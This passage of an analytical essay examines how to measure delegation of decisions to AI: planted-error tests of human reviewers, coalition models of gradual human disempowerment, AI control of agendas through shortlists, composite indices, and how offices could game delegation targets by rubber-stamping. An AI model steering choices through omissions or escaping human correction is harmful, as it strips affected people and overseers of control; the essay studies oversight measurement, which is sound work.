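A catch rate can turn a count of approvals into an estimate of who decides. Suppose that in an invented benefits office, people decide 20% of cases without AI, software settles 30% with no review, and people review the software's recommendation in the other 50%. The delegated share is 30% if every reviewed case counts as a human decision and 80% if none does. If the reviewers catch 20% of planted errors, the corrected share is:

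30 + 50 × (1 − 0.2) = 70%

The calculation makes the strong assumption that the share of planted errors reviewers catch equals the share of reviewed cases in which they really decide. It assumes that a reviewer catches the error whenever she judges a case herself and misses it whenever she simply clicks. If she studies a file but misses a subtle flaw, she has still made the decision, so the corrected share will be too high. It will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

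The 20% also needs a correction for guessing, because someone who rejects a fifth of all recommendations at random will catch a fifth of the planted errors. Let a be the share of cases the reviewer judges properly, and suppose that she rejects a fraction f of the rest at random. Then c = a + (1 − a) × f, which gives:

a = (c − f) ÷ (1 − f)

If c is 20% and f is 5%, a is 15.8% and the delegated share rises from 70% to 72%. For the teaching experts, with c at 44% and f at 10%, a is 38%. The two reviewers with a 2% override rate also get different values of a: 100% for the perfect one and zero for the one who guesses. To measure f, testers need some recommendations they know are right, perhaps because an independent panel has checked them.

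Small tests produce imprecise estimates. If an office plants 20 errors and its reviewers catch four, the catch rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 42%. The delegated share (before the correction for guessing) could then be between 59% and 76%. With 200 planted errors and 40 caught, the range narrows to 67–72%. Planting 200 errors would be little trouble for an office that reviews 50,000 cases a year, but impractical for a court that hears 300.

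A low overall catch rate can also result from a sensible division of effort. If reviewers study the 50 largest claims closely and approve 950 small ones with little checking, the average will make it look as if they have given up control, when they may have kept it where it matters most. Testers should plant errors in both large and small cases and report a separate catch rate for each.

### Review time, prediction and self-report

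Seeded-flaw tests take effort, and review time is the easiest evidence to add to them. At 240 words a minute, a 3,000-word file takes 12.5 minutes to read, so a reviewer who approves it after 40 seconds has not read it. A long review time doesn't show careful reading, because the reviewer may have left the file open during lunch.

Time matters most when work arrives faster than people can handle it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes institutions in this position, where approvals continue at the old pace and outsiders notice no change. Some reviewers approve or reject cases in batches, while others go by signals such as the applicant's reputation, which harms applicants who have none. Pistillo and colleagues expect the same pressure at AI companies, where people already review only a tiny fraction of what agents do. They think the volume and speed of AI output force reviewers to either rubber-stamp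 the work or hand the review to more agents.

Another test is whether people can predict what the system will do. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on an online forum, suggests that people have less power over a system if they cannot foresee important features of its behaviour. A tester could show reviewers new cases and ask what the system will recommend. Their scores should be compared with a baseline, because if the system refuses 70% of applicants, someone who always answers "refuse" will be right 70% of the time. A reviewer who is right 76% of the time has closed only 6 of the 30 points between that baseline and a perfect score. Even a high score would not show that people control the system, since most taxpayers can predict that the tax office will fine them for filing late.

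Asking people whether they feel in charge can also show whether a worker thinks her employer would support her if she overruled the software, but it is poor evidence of how well she judges. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people could decline to answer a question, but with AI advice and no money at stake, they almost stopped doing so. They answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, and they were more confident. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people relied on the AI less and overrode it more often. An override rate therefore depends partly on how an employer rewards its reviewers.

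A comment under *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that tests of individual reviewers miss cases where a reviewer notices an error but says nothing for fear of liability, or reports it to an office that takes weeks to act. Testers can catch these cases by planting an error, following it past the reviewer, and recording whether anyone stops it in time.

### Counting the groups that can settle a decision

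Decisions by committees, boards and parliaments need another kind of test, because no single reviewer makes them. Moon and Boudreaux's model for RAND uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle an outcome, and it is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) formally defines a dictator as a decisive coalition with one member.

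Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They argue that these measures apply to many kinds of decision and can reveal changes that speed up or slow down.

Suppose a hypothetical committee of five people decides by majority. Any three members can settle a matter, so there are ten minimal coalitions. With h human members, h × (h − 1) × (h − 2) ÷ 6 of these coalitions are all human. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace members one at a time.

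| AI members | Human share of seats | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 40% | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Each time an AI member replaces a person, the human share of seats falls by 20 points, but the first replacement removes six of the ten three-person groups that could settle a matter without AI. With two AI members, the three remaining people must all agree to decide by themselves. With three, people can no longer decide anything without AI support, and the AI members can decide everything without people. The share of seats doesn't show that this third replacement matters more than the others, because it falls by the same amount each time.

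Moon and Boudreaux identify three pathways by which people lose power. In disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. If two of the five members retire and nobody replaces them, a majority falls from three to two, and the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three. The members of these coalitions are all still human. In AI enfranchisement, which the table shows, AI systems gain decision-making power. Minimal coalitions still have three members, but their composition changes. In agenda control, AI systems influence which options reach the people who decide.

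These pathways lead to an end state that the model defines formally, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far a society is from that state. Boudreaux gives reasons people might not recover from it: the AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly.

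The number of coalitions can mislead unless one also knows who is in them. Five people who must all agree have only one minimal coalition, the whole committee, and it is decisive for every choice. Five AI members under majority rule have ten minimal coalitions, none of which includes a person. The metrics also treat members as separate, which may be wrong for AI. If the same model fills three seats, they will probably vote alike, and the all-AI coalition in the bottom row of the table would behave more like a single member with three votes.

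### When an AI writes the shortlist

Suppose the committee stays entirely human and must appoint one person from 200 applicants. An AI system reads the applications and sends the committee five names. The committee still has ten minimal coalitions, all human. But the AI has excluded 195 people whom the members never considered, and it could steer the choice by listing one strong candidate with four weak ones.

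An analyst who fills in the three metrics from a list of committee members will therefore miss the change. The model can represent the change if the analyst includes whoever writes the shortlist. To appoint an applicant, the AI must list her and three members must vote for her. Every minimal coalition then has four members, one of them the AI, and the number of all-human minimal coalitions falls from ten to zero even though nobody has lost a seat. The AI can exclude an applicant on its own, so it is a decisive coalition of one for exclusions.

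A rule that let any three members add an applicant to the shortlist would formally restore the ten all-human coalitions, but it would have no practical effect unless members sometimes looked through the other 195 applications. Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the pathways because people do not know about the options the AI has left out.

Omissions are hard to notice, even for a reviewer who is looking for mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were pieces of information he had deleted. Litvak tested software rather than people and did not measure false alarms, but his result suggests that a seeded-flaw test for a committee should include omissions. A tester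 could leave a strong applicant off the shortlist, see whether any member asks about the omission, and restore the name before the vote.

Another test is to have a human team read all 200 applications for each vacancy in a sample and pick a favourite, then check how often shortlists made by the AI and by a second human team include that favourite. Suppose the AI's shortlist includes it in 70 vacancies out of 100 and the second team's does in 75. The AI then agrees with the first team almost as often as another group of people does. Without the second team, a tester could mistake ordinary disagreement for a loss of control, as benjosaur warned about public consultations.

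### AI use that increases a person's control

A more basic objection is that delegation may leave people with more control. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that agents could guide citizens through complexity and protect them from manipulation, although it considers agenda-setting and the final choice too central to democracy to outsource. Boudreaux himself says that AI has increased his agency, because he can now build apps and simulations that he couldn't before. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* criticises many proposed metrics for mixing delegation that reduces people's control with delegation that doesn't. For example, everyone could use AI to write all their code without losing anything important.

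Two hypothetical shop owners each have an AI agent write all the code for an online shop, which neither could have built without AI. One decides in advance how returns, discounts and deliveries should work, tries the result and tells the agent what is wrong. The other types "make me a shop" and accepts whatever the agent produces.

Under the definition in *human empowerment in an ai society*, people lose power when they, or the values they endorse, lose causal influence over decisions. This would distinguish the two owners, because a tester could ask whether each shop would have turned out differently if its owner had wanted something else. Each owner would write down what she wants before seeing any output, and the tester would then plant ten departures from her list in it, such as a returns period of 14 days instead of 30. If the first owner catches nine and the second catches two, the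 first controls her shop and the second mostly doesn't.

The same test can give different results for different parts of the work. The first owner might catch every wrong price but miss every security hole, because she can't read code. She would control what the shop does but depend on the agent to keep it safe. That is better than having no shop, but it exposes her to risks she can't see.

For work that people could do without AI, a better test is to withhold the recommendation in some cases and compare the decisions. Suppose caseworkers agree with the software in 98% of cases when they see its advice, and their own decisions match its advice in 80% of similar cases when they don't. The advice has changed the outcome in about 18% of cases. The caseworkers may well decide better with it, and checking later which decisions turned out right would show whether they do. But their own judgment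 counts for less than their approvals suggest.

These tests take a person's wishes as given, which is a problem when the AI has helped form them. Someone who asks a chatbot what kind of shop to open before writing her list could catch all ten departures from the plan, even though the plan was never really hers. To guard against this, Boudreaux writes down his ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

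## Combining the measurements into one figure

Suppose a government had a reliable AI share for every field it cared about, each corrected for reviewers who approve without checking. To say how much delegation had grown overall, it would still have to combine the figures for stock trades, shift rotas, kettles and asylum letters. Statisticians do this with a composite index, a single score made by rescaling, weighting and combining several indicators. The best known is probably the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income.

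The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) lists ten steps for combining indicators into one figure. The four that matter most here are selecting the indicators, rescaling them, weighting and combining them, and testing how much the figure depends on those choices.

### Selecting and rescaling

An invented country has measured the share of decisions that AI makes in four domains, a year apart.

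| Domain | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | 70% | 72% |
| Management | 40% | 50% |
| Purchases by agents | 1% | 5% |
| Official decisions that AI drafts | 10% | 25% |

The OECD handbook tells index builders to define what they want to measure before they look at what data exist. It criticizes many indices for mixing inputs with outputs, such as an innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products. A delegation index would make the same mistake if it included the share of firms that use AI, which measures adoption. Even the last row of the table is doubtful, because an AI system that drafts a decision has not necessarily made it. A strict builder would drop that row. The simple average of the other three rises by 14%, from 37.0 to 42.3, compared with 26% for all four.

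Builders also have to fill the many gaps in delegation data. For example, the best figures for American futures trading end in October 2018. The easiest remedy is to repeat the last known value, which assumes that nothing has changed since. The handbook quotes the statisticians Dempster and Rubin, who call filling gaps "both seductive and dangerous", because people can forget that some of the values in a full table are guesses.

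Rescaling puts indicators with different units on one scale. Percentages already run from 0 to 100, so the builder can leave them alone, but a figure such as agent workdays per human workday has no upper limit. The most common method, called min-max, is:

score = 100 × (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

If the builder sets the ends of the scale at the lowest and highest values in the data, every domain in the invented country scores 0 in the first year and 100 in the second, so trading's rise of 2 points counts as much as drafting's rise of 15. Scores for past years can also change. If trading reaches 73% in the third year, its score for the second year falls from 100 to 67, even though the data for that year haven't changed. Builders can avoid this by fixing the ends of the scale in advance, but then they have to justify the ends they chose.

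Another method sets each domain's measurement to 100 in the first year and tracks growth from there. Trading reaches 103 in the second year, management 125, purchases 500 and drafting 250, for an average of 244. More than two-thirds of the increase in the average comes from purchases, where people still make 95% of the decisions.

### Weights and the rule for combining

The table shows what four common rules do to the same eight percentages.

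| Rule | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 30.3 | 38.0 | Up 26% |
| Average with 0.85 on trading and 0.05 on each of the others | 62.1 | 65.2 | Up 5% |
| Geometric mean | 12.9 | 25.9 | Doubles |
| Maximum | 70 | 72 | Up 3% |

In the second row, the first-year figure is 0.85 × 70 + 0.05 × (40 + 1 + 10) = 62.1. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four numbers, which is 70 × 40 × 1 × 10 in the first year. The maximum is the figure for the most delegated domain.

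A newspaper could report either that delegation had barely changed or that it had doubled, without falsifying anything. This example assumes the country's data are perfect, which real data never are, so the whole difference comes from the rule used to combine the measurements.

Weights are "essentially value judgements", in the handbook's words, whatever method the builder uses to choose them. Weighting by money would put nearly everything on trading, as in the second row of the table. Weighting by the number of people affected would favour management, and weighting by the number of decisions would favour whichever domain involves the most small decisions. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because their effect depends on how the builder divides up the list. If the country reports futures, shares and currencies as three domains, each at 70%, trading makes up half the list instead of a quarter,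 and the first year's average rises from 30.3 to 43.5.

Builders can instead give experts a fixed number of points to share out among the indicators. According to the OECD handbook, this is workable for up to 10 or 12 indicators, but experts may give the most points to whatever seems most urgent, even if it isn't what matters most. The handbook also shows how much the choice of weighting method can change a result, using the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations measure of how well countries create and use technology. Finland ranked first among 23 countries under all five ways of setting the weights, while Norway ranked anywhere from fifth to sixteenth.

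### Whether one domain can make up for another

Each rule also contains an assumption about whether less delegation in one domain can offset more in another. An average allows this fully, at a constant rate. With equal weights, a 10-point fall in management cancels a 10-point rise in purchases. With a weight of 0.85 on trading, one point in trading offsets 17 points in any other domain. That may be reasonable for someone who cares about the overall amount of human involvement, but it is much less so for someone who fears losing control of a particular institution, because returning shift rotas to managers would not make up for courts that no longer decided cases.

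The geometric mean lets high scores offset low ones less than the arithmetic mean does. In the handbook's example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and another scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6, so the country with uneven scores does worse. This suits an index of something good, such as living standards, where builders want to penalise a country that neglects one part.

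Because people may fear delegation, the rule works in reverse here. A domain with little delegation lowers the whole index, so shopping that people still do themselves offsets a great deal of automated trading. In the invented country, the rise in agent purchases from 1% to 5% alone raises the geometric mean by 50%. If agent purchases had started at 0%, the first year's index would have been zero, even with software making 70% of the trading decisions.

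A builder who wants each domain to count as essential should take the geometric mean of the shares that people keep. Those shares are 30, 60, 99 and 90 in the first year and 28, 50, 95 and 75 in the second, so their geometric mean falls from 63.3 to 56.2. Subtracting each mean from 100 gives a delegation score that rises from 36.7 to 43.8, or 19%. Complete delegation in any one domain sends this score to 100, so a country could score 100 just by fully automating its spam filters. The builder would have to decide beforehand which domains are important enough to have that effect.

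With the maximum, low measurements can't offset a high one. It could work as an alarm, but management, purchases and drafting could all rise to 72% without changing it.

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one domain to reinforce losses in others, and none of the four rules fits this. An average assumes that each part's contribution doesn't depend on the others. The OECD handbook gives an example from air pollution where that assumption fails. In laboratory experiments, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and ozone together harmed plants substantially more than the sum of their separate effects. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment on a country's economy, courts and media, so the choice between these rules rests on opinion for now.

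### Testing how much the choices matter

Builders can at least measure how much their own choices affect the result. The handbook describes a test in which a computer draws random weights, recalculates the index and repeats this 10,000 times. For an average of four numbers, builders can find the limits by hand. The invented country's index rises by 2 points if all the weight goes on trading and by 15 if it all goes on drafting. Every other set of weights gives a rise between those two.

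All four domains went up, so the combined figure rises whatever the weights, but the size of the rise depends on them. If trading had fallen to 60% while the others rose as before, even the direction would depend on the weights. The equal-weight average would go up from 30.3 to 35.0, and the trading-heavy one would go down from 62.1 to 55.0. A publisher could print the range of results under different weights beside the headline number, much as scientists give a carbon budget together with the chance that it will keep warming within the target. According to the handbook, very few studies of composite indices consider this uncertainty.

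### The AI Delegation Curve

ThinkWright's *AI Delegation Curve* already publishes a single figure for delegation and cites the Keeling Curve, the carbon dioxide record from Mauna Loa, as its model. It covers nine domains, which are content moderation, algorithmic trading, code generation, customer support, credit decisions, medical diagnosis, legal AI, hiring and education. Each domain's score combines three or four indicators from company transparency reports, regulatory filings, surveys and public benchmarks. Where no automatic source exists, ThinkWright enters a value by hand and cites its source.

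ThinkWright's *AI Delegation Curve* (2026) follows the same steps as the invented case. It rescales each indicator with min-max, using a historical baseline as the minimum and a theoretical ceiling as the maximum. It then takes a weighted average within each domain and another across the nine domains. It reports a result of 45.8 out of 100 for the second quarter of 2026, up 8.1 points since 2025, which implies a 2025 figure of 37.7 and a rise of about 21%.

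The project describes that number in conflicting ways. One description is "a single number tracking what percentage of consequential decisions are made by AI". Alongside the 45.8, the project describes a composite estimate of AI influence and the share of workflows delegated, and warns readers not to take it literally as a percentage of all human decisions.

The warning is right, because a score stops being a percentage of decisions as soon as its scale starts above 0% or ends below 100%. Suppose software makes 43% of the decisions in some domain. On a scale from 0% to 100%, the domain scores 43. If the scale starts at a historical baseline of 20%, the domain scores 100 × (43 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20) = 29. If the scale starts at 0% but ends at 60%, because the builder thinks software could never handle more cases than that, the domain scores 72. These endpoints are invented. Adding surveys of adoption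 moves the score even further from a percentage of decisions.

The choice of domains affects the number too. Three of the nine domains, content moderation, trading and credit, are among the fields where software took over earliest, while shift scheduling, government benefits and research at AI companies have no domain of their own. The rise of 8.1 points is also hard to interpret without the domain scores. If the domains had equal weights, all nine could have risen by 8.1 points, or two could have risen by about 36 while the other seven did not change.

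ThinkWright reports the increase "on the current measurement series", which suggests that the method has changed. It archives earlier published versions so that people can check them. This is good practice because any new indicator, baseline or weight can alter every past value. Researchers who compare two readings from the curve should take both from the same version.

According to ThinkWright, "the shape of the curve is the argument". The shape of the carbon dioxide curve comes from changes in the air, but the shape of the invented country's curve came mainly from the rule used to combine the measurements. The AI Delegation Curve is most useful for its collection of sources, and its composite is a rough sign of direction. Its code is free to reuse, so a sceptic could rerun it with other weights to see how much of the rise remains.

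### An index of what governments delegate

Political scientists have spent years measuring a different handover of authority, from governments to international bodies such as the World Trade Organization. Their Measure of International Authority shows how much work a careful index of delegation takes. Its builders also chose to keep some things separate.

*From Scoring to Aggregation* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for scoring 76 international organisations for every year from 1950 to 2010. The method covers six kinds of decision, including who may join, how to set the budget and what policy to adopt. Each kind is scored on who sets the agenda, who takes the final decision and who settles disputes. A body whose members take instructions from governments scores 0, and one fully independent of governments scores 1. In an invented organisation, an independent secretariat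 and the member governments can both propose a budget (0.5), only the governments adopt it (0), and a fairly weak tribunal hears disputes (0.4). Its delegation score for budgets is the average, (0.5 + 0 + 0.4) ÷ 3 = 0.3.

The rules for agenda-setting would suit AI quite well. Normally the agenda score is an average across all the bodies that can make proposals. But if all proposals on a policy must pass through the secretariat, the secretariat counts for half of the score, however many other bodies take part. An AI system that writes a committee's only shortlist is in the same position as that secretariat.

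For final decisions, Hooghe and colleagues instead use the score of the most independent body involved, because they want to know whether a decision has to get past somebody whom governments do not control. Their index therefore uses both an average and a maximum, and they give a reason for each.

They also explain the scores in terms of institutions. Average delegation rose from 0.16 in 1975 to 0.24 in 2010, which they describe as equivalent to replacing one-off arbitration between states with a standing tribunal that can hear private parties and authorise retaliation. This comparison lets a reader who has never heard of the index judge whether the change is large. An AI index would need similar comparisons, such as "equivalent to letting software decide all small loans without review".

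Governments can also give up control by pooling it, which means deciding jointly, for example by majority vote. Hooghe and colleagues score pooling separately from delegation and never add the two scores, which are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.14. The International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, decides a great deal by majority vote but leaves little to its staff. The Economic Community of West African States has a powerful secretariat and court, but its members keep a veto over nearly everything. Averaging the two scores would make both organisations look middling and hide that each is high on one and low on the other.

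The researchers had evidence for combining the delegation scores into one number, because the scores for the six kinds of decision tend to rise and fall together across organisations (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency that usually runs from 0 to 1, is 0.90). Nobody has shown that scores for delegation to AI do the same. If countries that delegate a lot of trading to AI do not also delegate a lot of welfare decisions to it, a combined score describes no real trait of those countries.

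A weakness of the index is that it scores formal rules, so it measures the right to decide and can miss who is really in control. For example, Hooghe and colleagues quote an observer who says the secretariat of the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation "hardly exercises even the modest role" its charter gives it. With AI, the index would probably err in the opposite direction and understate control, because software often has more influence than its formal role suggests.

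Even a well-run index of this kind needs correcting. In *International authority*, Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2023) extend the scores to 2019 and tell users to switch to version 4 because a small coding error in version 2 had changed some organisations' delegation scores. They could find the error because they publish the coding for each organisation.

### Power between people, and the target for biodiversity

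In 2025, academic researchers proposed an AI Power Disparity Index, which would measure which people gain when AI spreads, something a delegation index leaves out. It would compare technology companies, governments, universities and the rest of society in pairs. For each pair, it would record what resources the stronger side has, how it can use them, which of the other side's actions it can influence, and by how much. Nobody has produced scores yet. The researchers propose choosing the indicators by the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and answer again until their views stop changing.

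Two hospitals that both let software decide which patients a doctor sees first would have the same delegation score. A power index would distinguish them if one bought its software from a dominant supplier that could raise the price or change the model overnight, and the other ran a program that its own staff maintained. The proposal expresses doubt that a single number can describe an actor's power over everyone else, so it recommends publishing a profile of each actor, the pairwise scores and a written report.

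Conservationists have already debated whether to use a single number. In 2020 a group of scientists proposed a single target of fewer than 20 extinctions a year among described species. They modelled it on the 2°C limit for warming. Supporters thought governments would act on a target people could remember. Critics answered that a species can lose nearly all its population and its role in an ecosystem long before it dies out, so a count of extinctions shows the damage too late. They also feared that governments would neglect forests, soils and genetic diversity if the target covered only extinctions. In December 2022 governments agreed the Kunming–Montreal framework, which has four goals and 23 targets.

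Delegation is more like biodiversity than carbon dioxide because decisions, like species but unlike CO2 molecules, are not interchangeable. A close equivalent to counting extinctions would be counting the functions that people can no longer take back from AI. That count would measure the harm that worries people most, but only after it had happened.

### The case for a panel and the case for one number

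The alternative to an index is a panel, a fixed set of indicators reported side by side. Kulveit and colleagues lean this way. For the economy, they would track AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest the proportion of widely consumed content that AI produces and how common close relationships between people and AI become. For the state, they suggest the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still follow it, AI's role in courts, policy-making and security, and whether voting still changes policy. They also want research on how changes in one of these systems affect the others.

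Adding the complexity of laws to a share of national income would make no sense, but comparing the two might show, for example, that laws got harder to follow in the same years that ministries began drafting them with AI. *Plotting the Tasks Users Delegate to AI is Key for Product Planning* gives another reason to keep measures apart. Delegation comes in degrees, unlike a purchase, which happens either online or offline, so researchers have to record how much people hand over as well as how often.

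A panel also makes errors easier to find. If the management figure jumps because a statistics office changed its question, readers can see which line jumped and ask why. In an average of nine domains, the same jump could look like a general trend.

The arguments for a single figure are mostly about attention. The OECD handbook lists several: a single score is easier to interpret than a long list, helps the public hold governments to account, and draws the media to a subject. It also quotes a summary of the long dispute between "aggregators", who think a single figure captures something real and gets noticed, and "non-aggregators", who would stop at a good set of indicators because they consider any weights used to combine them arbitrary.

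Another argument for a single number is that its builder has to state the weights openly, where others can criticize them. Readers of a panel of separate indicators also weight them, but privately. If six indicators rise and four fall, a company can quote the four and a campaigner the six, and neither has to explain the choice.

On balance, a panel of separate measurements is currently a better choice than a single composite figure. The strongest reason is that the weights in a composite should reflect how much harm each kind of delegation does, and nobody knows that, so the composite would mostly reflect its builder's opinion. Giving up the single figure also loses less than it seems to, because when every measurement in the panel rises, any average of them rises too, and when they disagree, readers need to know it. A publisher who still wants a headline figure could give the range across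 several sets of weights. The case for a single number would become much stronger if later research established which kinds of delegation are hardest to reverse.

### Against the standard of carbon dioxide

The table checks two candidates against the six properties that make the carbon dioxide figure useful. The first is the AI Delegation Curve. The second, which is much narrower, is the share of one kind of decision, such as whether to approve a benefit claim, that software makes, corrected using planted errors.

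| Property of the CO2 figure | AI Delegation Curve | Corrected share of benefit claims |
|---|---|---|
| The same unit everywhere | No, a score out of 100 has no unit | Yes, if offices agree on what counts as one claim |
| A single site can represent the whole | No | No, but a national agency could collect every office's logs |
| It accumulates | No | No, an office can take decisions back while it still has trained staff |
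| Each source converts into a share of the total | Only through the weights | Yes, by counting claims |
| A known link to harm | No | Partly, since auditors can count wrongful refusals |
| Contributors cannot easily falsify it | Partly, since it draws on many sources, but companies supply some of them | Partly, since inspectors can plant errors |

The narrow measure is better on units, contributions and the link to harm because it is narrow, and it doesn't cover trading or courts. Neither candidate measure accumulates over time, which may be the most serious gap. A panel could partly fill it by counting trained staff, such as the people in each benefits office who have decided a claim without software in the past year.

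Climate policy relies on a single number, but behind it is a panel of figures, the national accounts of emissions. Governments trust the number partly because they can check the accounts against measurements of the atmosphere. Accounts of delegation to AI systems have no such independent check.

### When an indicator becomes a target

An index becomes less reliable once somebody has a reason to influence it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments base policy on them. The general idea that a measure gets worse when it becomes a target is now called Goodhart's law. For example, in the 2000s, emergency departments in England had to deal with patients within four hours of arrival, and some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside because the clock started only when they came through the door.

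A target for delegation would be easy to game in a similar way. Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a month, software settles 6,000 of them alone, and a new rule limits the automated share to 40%. The office could train people to decide another 2,000 claims. It could also send 2,000 of the software's decisions to an officer who clicks "approve" every five seconds, which would take less than three hours a month. The reported share would fall to 40%, but claimants would get the same decisions as before. Or the office could log each human decision as three steps, which would triple the human count from 4,000 to 12,000 and bring the automated share down to 6,000 ÷ 18,000 = 33%.

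Planting errors would reveal that the officer is clicking through claims without checking them. If the officer catches 5% of the errors, the corrected share is 40 + 20 × 0.95 = 59%, almost where it started. A fixed definition of a claim would prevent the office from counting steps instead of claims.

The rule for combining domains also determines where a government can most easily improve its score. The OECD handbook counts this as an advantage of the geometric mean, which gives countries a stronger incentive to work on their lowest scores. For delegation, that incentive is misdirected, because it rewards cutting delegation where it is already lowest. If the invented country pushed agent purchases back down from 5% to 1%, its geometric mean would fall by a third, from 25.9 to 17.3. To get the same result from trading, it would have to cut the automated share from 72% to about 14%. Banning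 a few shopping agents would therefore look like a major success under the geometric mean, while the same ban would lower the index by only one point under equal weights and leave it unchanged under the maximum.

A ministry that has promised savings from AI, or a company that sells agents, may instead want a high figure, and could get one by including cases that a person actually decided. A publisher therefore has to guard against both overcounting and undercounting, which is another reason to take the records from logs that somebody outside the organisation can inspect.

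Planted errors would eventually become unreliable if an office's budget depended on the catch rate, because managers would have a reason to teach their reviewers what the tests look like. Laboratory staff similarly learned to recognise the samples that came in unusual packaging. Inspectors would have to keep changing the errors, and would probably still lag behind the offices with the most to lose.

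## Coordinating with and without an agreed measure

A company or government that limits delegation on its own gives up the benefits while its rivals keep theirs. Most proposals for limits therefore depend on several parties acting together. An agreed measure might help them do this, but how much depends on what they don't know, as a small game can illustrate.

### Ten companies and a threshold

In a game with invented numbers, ten companies each decide whether to delegate some kind of work to AI. A company that delegates gains 1, but if the number delegating reaches a certain threshold, all ten lose 5, whether or not they delegated. The game is a simple version of the danger Bostrom called "worse global warming", in which many sensible choices add up to a disaster.

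Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is six. If five companies delegate, no company gains by changing. Any of the five would lose its gain of 1 by stopping. A sixth company would gain 1 but trigger the loss, which would leave it at −4 instead of 0. The group can therefore stop at five, but it can also get stuck with all ten delegating and each at −4. If one company then stopped, nine would still be delegating, and it would fall to −5. To reach the better result, the companies have to talk to each other and agree on which five may delegate.

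Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 20. Each extra company that delegates raises the chance of the loss by 0.05, which adds 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 to its own expected loss. This is less than its gain of 1, so it delegates whatever the others do. When all ten delegate, the chance of the loss is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5, and each company's expected payoff is 1 − (0.5 × 5) = −1.5, compared with 0 if none had delegated. Each company that delegates adds 2.5 to the ten companies' combined expected loss but bears only a tenth of that.

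The companies can still coordinate if they are slightly unsure of the threshold. If it could be any of m neighbouring numbers, each further company that delegates within that range loses 5 ÷ m on average, which exceeds its gain of 1 only if m is less than 5. When the threshold could be 5, 6 or 7, a fifth company would lose 1.67 on average to gain 1, so the group can stop at four. When it could be anything from 3 to 8, the average loss is only 0.83, so all ten delegate.

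### Not knowing the level and not knowing the threshold

A delegation metric would tell the companies how many of them already delegate, which matters a great deal when they know the threshold. Suppose a company knows that the threshold is six but can't see what the other nine are doing, and it thinks every number from zero to nine is equally likely. Its own choice triggers the loss only if exactly five others delegate, which has a one in ten chance. The expected loss is 0.5, which is less than the gain from delegating, so the company delegates. If all ten reason this way, they all end at −4. A public count of five would prevent this, because a sixth company would know that delegating would trigger the loss.

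The same count doesn't help a company that doesn't know the threshold. Suppose it sees nine others delegating and no harm so far. The threshold could still be any number from 10 to 20, so joining has a one in eleven chance of triggering the loss. The expected loss is about 0.45, so the company joins.

Climate negotiators know the current level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere extremely well but are unsure what level is dangerous. By one widely discussed estimate, the danger point for the polar ice sheets is between 350 and 550 parts per million. Nobody knows the current level of delegation to AI or the threshold at which it becomes dangerous, and there may be no such threshold. A good metric would remove only the uncertainty about the current level.

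### Experiments with real money

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) began a long series of experiments in which volunteers play games like this for cash. In that study, six players each received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, paid €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. Otherwise they lost it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

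If every player pays €2 in every round, the group reaches the target exactly and each player keeps €20. If nobody pays, a player expects to keep €4 at the highest risk, 90%, €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest. Cooperation clearly pays only at 90%, and even then only five of the ten groups reached the target, according to the news agency IPS. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that contributions rose with the risk but that most groups narrowly missed the target, which is the worst result because the players have paid and still face the loss.

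Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know the threshold. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in 40 groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. Each student lost €15 unless the group bought enough chips to reach the threshold. Each also received a separate €20 so that nobody would lose money overall. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, though neither was binding.

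Some groups of students knew the threshold, while others knew only a range, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the number from that range afterwards. Barrett and Dannenberg varied the size of the loss in the same way.

| What players knew | Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Average chips bought by a group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
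| Threshold only | 150 | €10 to €20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 100 to 200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
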